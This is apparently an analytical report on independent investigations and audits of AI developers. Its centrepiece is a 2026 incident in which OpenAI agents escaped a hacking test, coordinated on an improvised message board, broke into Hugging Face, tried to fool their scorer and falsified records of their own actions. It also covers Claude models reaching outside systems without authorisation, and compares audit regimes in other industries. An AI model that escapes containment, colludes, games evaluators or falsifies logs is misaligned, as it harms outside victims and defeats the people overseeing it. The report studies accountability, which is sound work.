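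## One investigation in detail: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which deal with harm that might happen, this investigation concerned harm that had already happened and that the victim had made public. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings and, at unusual length, the terms of the investigation. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

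### Seven questions

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was fair, though it might also help the company share the blame. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the instructions require, and most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

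OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The terms excluded earlier trouble during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of its response. The investigators also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

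The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in six days. They needed the credits because an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the reading of roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. The investigators could not keep the credits as income, so the credits are less worrying than a fee of that size.

The use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts is more worrying, because the model had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They noticed no outright lies, but were not confident they would have detected one.

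The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI had encrypted the model and restricted access to it after the attack, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant no outsider could rerun the model to see what else it might have done.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used, and the investigators noted the omission.

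Their report opens with a redaction statement, which tells readers whether anything removed mattered to the conclusions. According to the statement, OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the cuts marked in the text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a more informative version, a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Besides redacting material, OpenAI gave feedback on the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

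### How two days became six

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for more and received about 200. A full copy of the message board arrived late on the final day. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the data was.

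They then told OpenAI it could either supply a broader set of records or let them continue with what they had and describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to reconstruct, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August.

During that visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI later repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts the investigators had been using to explain the attack covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

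They recorded this limitation in a second draft. After reading it, OpenAI collected a much fuller set of transcripts and invited them back for 15 and 16 August. When they repeated the test on the new data, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and found a likely or certain writer for six more. They estimated that the transcripts now contained a little over 90% of the board's activity during the week of the attack.

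Sampling of this kind lets an outsider check a developer's selection of evidence instead of trusting it. But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board. It copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to delete messages. The investigators thought deletion was unlikely but could not rule it out. An agent that joined the attack without using the board could also be missing from both sources.

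OpenAI chose not to supply the broader data when the investigators first proposed it, but supplied most of it after a draft described how little they had seen. The investigators seem to have got more evidence through their right to publish the limits of their access than by asking. In Milgrom's model, buyers put similar pressure on a seller when they can tell that something is missing.

### What the outsiders added

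Wijk and colleagues changed the public understanding of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, whereas press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the permitted way, and they spent most of their effort trying to fool it. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check, so the agents could probably have handed in their improper answers and passed.

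OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. That is accurate but understates the problem, because agents that study how their overseers judge them could spoil many tests, whereas stealing answers spoils only one.

The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents in the data showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying part of a record. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people. But the investigators acknowledged that a sufficiently skilful falsification might leave no trace, and every intermediary that reads transcripts depends on their being true.

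The investigators report that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents and the messages between agents that its staff had shown at a security conference on 5 August. The outside investigators filled part of this gap by quoting real messages and explaining that the instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness in each program and warned that they would fail if they used another.

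### What only OpenAI disclosed

For the weeks before the attack and the days after it, the public has to rely on OpenAI, whose report contains a record of missed warnings:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to agents in the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
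- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software store, and took it offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The events that led to the attack began the next day.
- **19 July:** Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and set off another alert.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, and it told the public a day later. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

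OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also said that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped the importance of the message board. Companies rarely invent unflattering facts about themselves, so these admissions are probably true, but no independent investigator has established whether they are complete. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, not reporting to the public.

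The missed warnings of 27 June and 5 July fell within the dates OpenAI set for the outside investigation, but the investigation did not cover them because none of its seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff did. The investigators could therefore tell the public a great deal about the agents but almost nothing about the people responsible for them.

Hugging Face spoke publicly before OpenAI did. OpenAI staff did not publicly describe the May message boards until August, after an attack on another company had made the subject unavoidable. If an escape harms nobody outside the developer, an investigator who needs the developer's invitation is unlikely to hear of it.

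### Writing with the next invitation in mind

The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this concern, along with METR's need for good relations with developers, had affected their judgement calls while they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. They added that they stood by their substantive claims and their conclusions on the seven questions.

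Both statements can be true. The investigators explained how they counted the agents and messages and how uncertain the counts are, which left little room for a wish to be invited back to distort the numbers. That wish could more easily have affected what they put first, which adjectives they chose, and how strongly they objected to a cut. Readers might reasonably discount the praise for OpenAI, including the remark that the exercise set "an excellent precedent", but they cannot tell which criticisms were softened or whether any were removed.

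This is Tirole's problem of a supervisor who hopes for future favours, except that the motive is partly public-spirited. The investigators wanted other developers to be willing to do the same, but softened criticism has the same effect on the reader whatever the reason for it.

### What an air accident investigator can do

Critics on an online forum for people worried about AI risk thought the investigators had done good work, but objected to the small team, the narrow range of dates, the lack of access to the main model and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to examine its fellow agents. One argued that OpenAI got the credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one. That critic wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air accidents, with a law to compel companies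 if they would not agree.

The NTSB can investigate an accident without an invitation from the companies involved. Operators must notify it of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records, and it can subpoena evidence and witnesses. It does rely on the airline and the manufacturer, which usually join an investigation as "parties", lend engineers and help establish the facts. They can submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the agency's board members decide on the final report. The NTSB also opens a public file of the factual evidence, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning.

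The NTSB can publish a company's trade secrets when necessary to protect health and safety, normally after telling the company and hearing its objections. In return, the law bars anyone from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording.

OpenAI's investigators had hardly any of these protections. OpenAI chose the dates, helped choose the questions, supplied the evidence and decided what was too sensitive to publish. In October, evaluators and developers were still arguing over whether evaluators should accept such terms, including over editorial control.

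The voluntary approach had the advantage of speed. The investigators published about six weeks after the attack, while the NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a final report, though it issues a short preliminary one within about a month. Without OpenAI's invitation, the public would probably not know why the agents attacked or that some had falsified their records, because the evidence for both was in OpenAI's files and no American agency had the power to demand them for an investigation of this kind. Wijk and colleagues thought it very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened.

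That is a good reason to accept the invitation, but a weaker reason to leave the arrangement as it is. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to cooperate after a public attack on a well-known company. A developer whose agents escaped without a visible victim would have less reason to cooperate, and a duty to report and a power to investigate would matter most in such a case.

### METR's list, and Anthropic's incidents

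METR described what a proper investigation would need just before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises its recommendations. METR said independent researchers should lead the investigation of the most serious incidents, or at least review it in depth. They should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. METR also thought it would help to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed.

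METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but said that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard, the Hugging Face investigation was a good first stage, but it left out the causes in training, which METR had considered one of the two main subjects.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms in September. METR is to investigate four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests.

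| What METR asked for | OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Anthropic, four incidents (as announced) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model | Not specified |
| Complete transcripts | A little over 90% of activity on the board, within fixed dates | Includes transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth | Staff may share confidential information |
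| Search the training data | No | Not specified |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises | Eight weeks, extendable if both agree |

The entries for Anthropic describe what it has promised, while those for OpenAI describe what happened. METR also has much less to study in Anthropic's case, and much more time to study it. Anthropic's incidents involved seven test runs, each by a single agent, and the company says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Anthropic's summary of the agreement does not cover who decides what METR may publish.

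While assembling files for METR in August, before the investigation began, Anthropic found the fourth incident in a group of transcripts that its July search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident eventually, but preparing for an outside review led it to do so sooner.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could reach was a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, discounting considerable evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic made this correction without METR's help, but its first account, published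 in a hurry, was more flattering.

Anthropic also published the transcript of the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Anyone can read the transcript and dispute Anthropic's interpretation. Readers of the Hugging Face investigation have only selected messages and thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, though OpenAI would have had far more material to clear for release.

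METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. If the eight weeks began in September, they ended by late November unless the two sides extended them. METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

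## Auditors paid by those they check: experiments and other industries

AI developers choose most of the outside evaluators who examine them and pay some of them. An outsider can't tell from an audit report whether this arrangement softened the findings, because there is rarely a more trustworthy report to compare it with. Researchers studying other industries have sometimes had such a report. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists worked with a regulator to change how some factories got their auditors.

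### A trial on 473 factories

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

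Gujarat's audit scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed fresh certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings. AI developers and evaluators are now negotiating cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules, and Gujarat's experience shows that such rules can exist for years without ensuring honest audits.

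The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the economists randomly chose 233 of them and changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, at the same spot and without warning, typically about ten days later. The economists called these visits backchecks.
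- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the ordinary system. Near the end, the colleges also backchecked a sample of these, so the economists could check how accurate the reports were in both groups.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke. They put 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The backchecks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The pattern was similar across all the pollutants:

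| | Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | Readings within the limit on a backcheck |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | about 85% | about 56% |
| All four changes | about 67% | about 62% |

If nearly all the errors favoured the factories, a report of compliance was wrong about one time in three under the ordinary system and about one time in twelve under the new one. The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

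Better auditors did not cause the improvement. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories it was assigned to than at factories that hired it.

Pollution also fell at the factories with assigned auditors, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, which an honest report was likely to trigger only at the dirtiest factories. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power or water in under 10% of cases when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

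### What an AI audit could copy

The economists made all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they have weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at factories still under the ordinary system, presumably because they realised someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. Backchecks therefore look like the most important change, because nobody could have rewarded accuracy without them.

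Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest change to make in AI, but it would matter little to METR, which takes no fee but depends on access.

Random assignment is less useful when there are so few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas very few organisations could do what METR does inside Anthropic, and a lottery might well give a developer the auditor it would have chosen. The important thing is that the developer can neither choose nor refuse its auditor. A public body could ensure this without a lottery, as the European Commission can when it appoints experts to examine a model. The economists also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an AI auditor certainly does. They say auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, though they think American experience shows that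 this is not enough without a regulator.

Backchecks would be much harder for AI models. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two teams testing an AI model may get different results by chance, or because one was better at drawing out dangerous behaviour, and there is no agreed limit for deciding which result should cause alarm. The developer may also have changed the model before the second team tests it.

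A second evaluator could still backcheck parts of an audit by rerunning a random fifth of the tests on a frozen copy of the model kept by the developer. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did something similar with random samples of messages, although they were checking the developer's evidence, not another auditor's work. A judgement that a risk is "very low" seems much harder to backcheck, because two careful people could read the same files and disagree.

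Duflo and colleagues mention another way to score auditors, a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They used backchecks instead because pollution varies by itself. For AI, Rahman's idea might be easier to use than backchecks. An institute could train a model to have a hidden fault, mix it in with ordinary models, and count how many auditors find it. That would measure skill, but it would measure honesty only if the auditors had as much to lose by reporting the planted fault as by reporting a real one.

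Auditors in Gujarat also reported so many readings just under the limit that their misreporting was evident. That pattern was visible only because there were hundreds of factories. With five AI developers, risk ratings that all fell just short of the level requiring action might be a coincidence.

### Bond ratings and factory inspections

The credit ratings industry provides a test of what happens when only the payer changes. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. It originally charged the investors who used its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch in 1970, so until 1974 the same bond often had one rating paid for by its issuer and another paid for by investors (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*).

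Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds while S&P still charged investors. After S&P switched to charging bond issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. The switch was not a randomized experiment, and other things may have changed in 1974, but to explain the result they would have had to affect only those bonds. The study is good evidence that payment matters most when a client is lucrative or has something to hide, and both may be true of an AI developer with a new flagship model.

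Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It explains that a contract with the issuer should improve the flow of non-public information. On this view, S&P gave higher ratings partly because it had more information.

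An AI auditor on good terms with a developer may likewise see more and also judge more leniently. Economists could separate these two effects in bond ratings by waiting to see which bonds defaulted, but nobody can do this with AI risk ratings.

Having someone other than the audited company pay also has drawbacks. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the paying investors' position influenced participants' ratings. Such experiments greatly simplify a rater's job, but the worry is reasonable. A donor who fears AI may prefer an alarming report, and a government that wants investment may prefer a calm one. In the experiment, the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny can counteract it. This is a reason to publish AI audits in enough detail for other experts to find mistakes,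 whoever pays.

Factory audits raise a different problem, which is familiarity. Many brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when:

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
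- the team had visited that supplier before
- the team had less experience or training
- everyone on the team was male

The study compared ordinary audits and had no backchecks, so a short list of violations might mean a lenient auditor or a good factory. Suppliers that volunteer to pay for their audits may have less to hide, and a returning team may find fewer violations because the supplier fixed the ones found on the last visit. The results on experience and training are harder to attribute to factory conditions, unless brands send their best auditors to the worst factories.

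AI auditors cannot avoid auditing the same developers repeatedly. METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports became fewer largely because Anthropic addressed them, though the factory study raises the possibility that familiarity played a part. Familiarity also helped, since a newcomer would probably have missed the assumption that Anthropic dropped from its 2026 report. Keeping the experienced auditor and sometimes adding a second one who has never worked with the developer would be a sensible compromise.

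### The Huawei centre

For several years, one of the most critical public accounts of a technology company's products came from a laboratory owned by the company itself, the Chinese firm Huawei. Britain's telephone networks used a lot of Huawei equipment, and in 2010 the government and Huawei agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, at Huawei's expense. Its staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018, could examine the company's source code and needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

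From 2014 a board oversaw the centre, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired it. Senior Huawei executives sat on the board alongside officials and people from the phone companies. The board tried to work by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. The government paid Ernst & Young to check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

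In 2016 the Oversight Board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) advised that the risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it offered "only limited assurance". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and said that the company had made no material progress. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government to that date.

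The board reported that the centre had found 70 full copies of four different versions of the same security library in one version of the software for a mobile phone base station. A later version was much tidier but still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. The report had no confidential annex, so readers could see the board's full analysis. The board agreed to consider Huawei's claims of commercial sensitivity only if it could still report on the risks. All the members, including those from Huawei, approved the report.

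Huawei's funding evidently did not soften the 2018 or 2019 reports, most likely because the company paid for the centre without controlling who ran it or what the board published. Because the board reported every year, any silence would also have been noticeable. Huawei had a strong reason to accept this arrangement because it wanted British phone companies to keep buying its equipment.

The arrangement had weaknesses. In 2019 the board revealed that the centre had reported many of the problems in 2016, the same year the board publicly said the risks were under control, and that Huawei had rejected the findings. The board also had an interest in defending a scheme it had supervised for years, and it presented the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the scheme was working properly. Criticising a Chinese company may also have been politically easier than criticising a British or American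 one, though the board said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference.

The centre also struggled to show that the code it examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was too disorderly to reproduce reliably. AI testers have a similar problem when a developer changes a model after testing. It is easy to check that two copies of a model's weights are identical, but the safeguards, instructions and tools around the weights also affect what the model does, and these may differ.

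Several obstacles to copying Gujarat's system matter much less here. A centre like this needs only one developer and one team, with no lottery. It also doesn't need an industry-wide standard, because the Banbury staff judged Huawei partly by Huawei's own rules. The company had required its programmers since 2013 to avoid certain unsafe functions, but the centre found that about a fifth of one kind of call still used them. AI developers publish safety frameworks, and an evaluator with enough access could check in the same way whether staff follow them. That would show whether a company keeps its promises, though the promises may be too weak.

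Staff would be hard to find. Clearance typically took six months and ruled out many of the centre's applicants, and AI evaluators are already scarce.

The biggest obstacle is a lack of bargaining power. The British government could influence whether Huawei kept an important market, but it has much less influence over Anthropic, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed. The American government and the European Commission have more power over developers, and either could probably insist on a similar arrangement. It is much less certain that either would publish critical reports, as the Huawei board did.

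### Faults that stay secret for a year

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Brundage and colleagues modeled their proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI on it. The public part of an inspection report covers faults in individual audits. Under an unusual rule, criticisms of the firm's system of quality control go into a separate part, which the PCAOB publishes only if the firm doesn't fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Congress wrote this rule into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as the PCAOB explains, so the board cannot drop it.

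The rule gives a firm a reason to fix its faults, and the inspector decides whether it has succeeded. But the threat of published criticism does not always work. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that the PCAOB published criticisms of both firms for the fourth year in a row. Perhaps the faults were hard to fix, or clients did not care enough about the criticism for it to hurt the firms.

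Outsiders cannot tell how often the threat of publication works, because faults fixed in time are not made public. If inspectors find serious faults at ten firms and nine fix them in time, the public hears about one firm, and the other nine look the same as firms that had no faults. That is acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether a firm's controls are sound now, but much less useful to someone deciding how far to trust the firm next year. The PCAOB also chose early on to leave the name of the company whose audit was faulty out of its inspection reports, according to its *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, so investors cannot tell which accounts to doubt.

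Recent events make the reports harder to interpret. Inspection results for the largest firms have improved sharply, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the firms got better or the Securities and Exchange Commission had brought the PCAOB under its control. It calls any answer speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

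The PCAOB's mostly new board also plans to look at firms' overall quality control instead of faults in specific audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This may be sensible, since a bad system produces many bad audits. But the law keeps criticisms of quality control secret for the first year. Unless the board finds another way to report its results, the public could learn less from these broader inspections.

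A deadline of this kind would suit some AI findings well. For example, AISI could give each company a fixed time to repair the vulnerabilities AISI finds before release, then publish any that remain. CAISI could use the same rule for American models. The rule would answer the objection that early publication helps attackers. Developers could also write it into their contracts with private auditors without waiting for a law.

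Twelve months would be far too long, because a developer may have replaced the model by then. A few weeks or months would be more sensible, with a published count of the faults found and fixed so that successes stayed on record. Inspectors could retry a known way round a safeguard to check that it had been fixed. Retesting would not settle a suspicion that a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, because a model that had merely become better at noticing tests would also look fixed.

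## How the US drug regulator publishes from confidential files

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Companies send it confidential files, and when it approves a new drug, it must publish its own scientists' reviews of those files. The inspectors who check American audit firms, by contrast, must keep some of their criticisms secret for a year. Researchers have used the FDA's reviews to show that medical journals gave doctors too favorable a picture of antidepressants. But until 2025 the FDA kept quiet about most of the drugs it turned down. Its openness also did not stop it from approving an Alzheimer's drug in 2021 that its outside advisers had rejected.

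### From the company's file to a public memo

A drug company cannot choose which evidence to give the FDA. Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires an application to include "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and works. The FDA usually knows what to expect, because a company must send it the plans for a drug's first human trials and wait 30 days in case the agency objects. Reviewers would probably notice if a later trial were missing from the application. The FDA can therefore come close to checking that a company has reported everything it knows, as Milgrom's result requires.

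The company also supplies its data on individual patients, and FDA statisticians redo the analysis. They compare the results with the plan the company filed before the trial. Without that comparison, a company that had measured ten outcomes could present the best one as its original goal. Medical officers, pharmacologists and chemists review their own parts of the file, and inspectors visit some trial sites to compare the reported data with patients' records.

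Company fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. This arrangement differs from the one that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits because a company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot take the drug to a more lenient American regulator.

Publication has had a deadline since 2007. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* explains, the agency would have lost a lot of money that year if Congress had not renewed its fee programmes, and Congress added new duties to the same bill. One of them is now section 505(l)(2), in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it has 30 days to post an "action package" online. For other drugs, the 30 days start when it receives a third request under the Freedom of Information Act. The package must contain:

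- the documents FDA staff wrote while reviewing the application
- a summary of every discipline's conclusions, including disagreements with the company or within the review team and how the agency resolved them
- the decision memo from senior officials, with a separate review if they disagree with the summary
- the names of the staff who took part in the decision, if they consent

The law also forbids both managers and reviewers to change a scientific review once it is final. An official who overrules a reviewer therefore has to do so in writing, in the same package as the review. A reviewer who expects conflict can still soften the review while it is a draft.

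The FDA redacts the files itself, using definitions that apply to every company. Its rules define a trade secret fairly narrowly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make a product. Confidential commercial information is a looser category that covers valuable business data a company customarily keeps private. The agency typically removes manufacturing details and leaves the trial results. Officials who release protected information without authority can go to prison, so they have a reason to remove too much.

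Readers of the package can follow an agency statistician's argument and see where a colleague disagreed, but they can't rerun the analysis because the package doesn't include the patient data.

### Questioning the evidence in public

The memos come out too late to affect the decision. For some drugs, the FDA releases part of the file earlier, when it asks an advisory committee of outside experts for its opinion. The agency normally posts the company's briefing paper and its own at least two business days before the meeting. The company and the FDA each present their case, the members question them, and anyone, including patients, can speak during a public hearing. The members then vote at the same time, so that they can't copy each other's votes, and each explains their vote for the record.

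Federal law requires the FDA's advisory committee meetings to be open except in unusual circumstances. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that only two of 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 were closed. They point out that companies' trial results that would otherwise stay confidential can become public at a meeting.

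The FDA chooses its advisory committee members, and about half of those who sat from 2017 to 2021 were temporary, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The agency can grant a waiver to an expert with a financial interest in the outcome, but it must publish the interest and its reasons for the waiver before the meeting. METR voluntarily discloses its ties to AI developers in a similar way. Even with the FDA's disclosure rules, its staff raised concerns internally in July 2026 about conflicts of interest before a panel on peptides, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. The panel then narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite what Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called a lack of substantive evidence.

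Advisory committee votes don't bind the FDA. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee. They found no association between members' conflicts of interest and the chance of a departure, though conflicts could still have changed how members voted.

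Daval and colleagues report closer agreement. The FDA followed 262 of 298 votes (88%), and when it departed from a vote, it was usually more lenient than the committee. The two studies cover different years and products, but much of their disagreement about leniency comes from how long after each vote they tracked the FDA's decisions. A year after the vote, the FDA had approved only eight of 66 new drugs that committees had voted against. By late 2022, it had approved 20 of the 60 whose negative votes no later meeting had reversed. New evidence may have justified many of those approvals, but the FDA rarely called the committee back to review it.

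High agreement is also hard to interpret. The committees may persuade the FDA, or they may just predict what it was going to do. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the FDA sets up the meeting to get the answer it wants. The agency decides which drugs go to a committee, who attends and how to word the question. A report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government lists consistency in choosing topics and reliable wording among the essentials of useful outside advice.

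The FDA has been using its advisory committees less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and cite earlier research showing that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The investment bank Jefferies, which counts differently, found seven meetings in 2025 and three decisions that went against the committee's vote, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven meetings are too few to show that the FDA now ignores advice more often. The drop in meetings is stronger evidence of a change, because the head of the drug centre had said he didn't think committees on individual drugs were needed.

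No drug committee then met for nine months. One met on 30 April 2026 and voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 for another, as McKenzie reports in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. The 2007 amendments require the FDA either to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to explain why it did not, and explaining is much less work.

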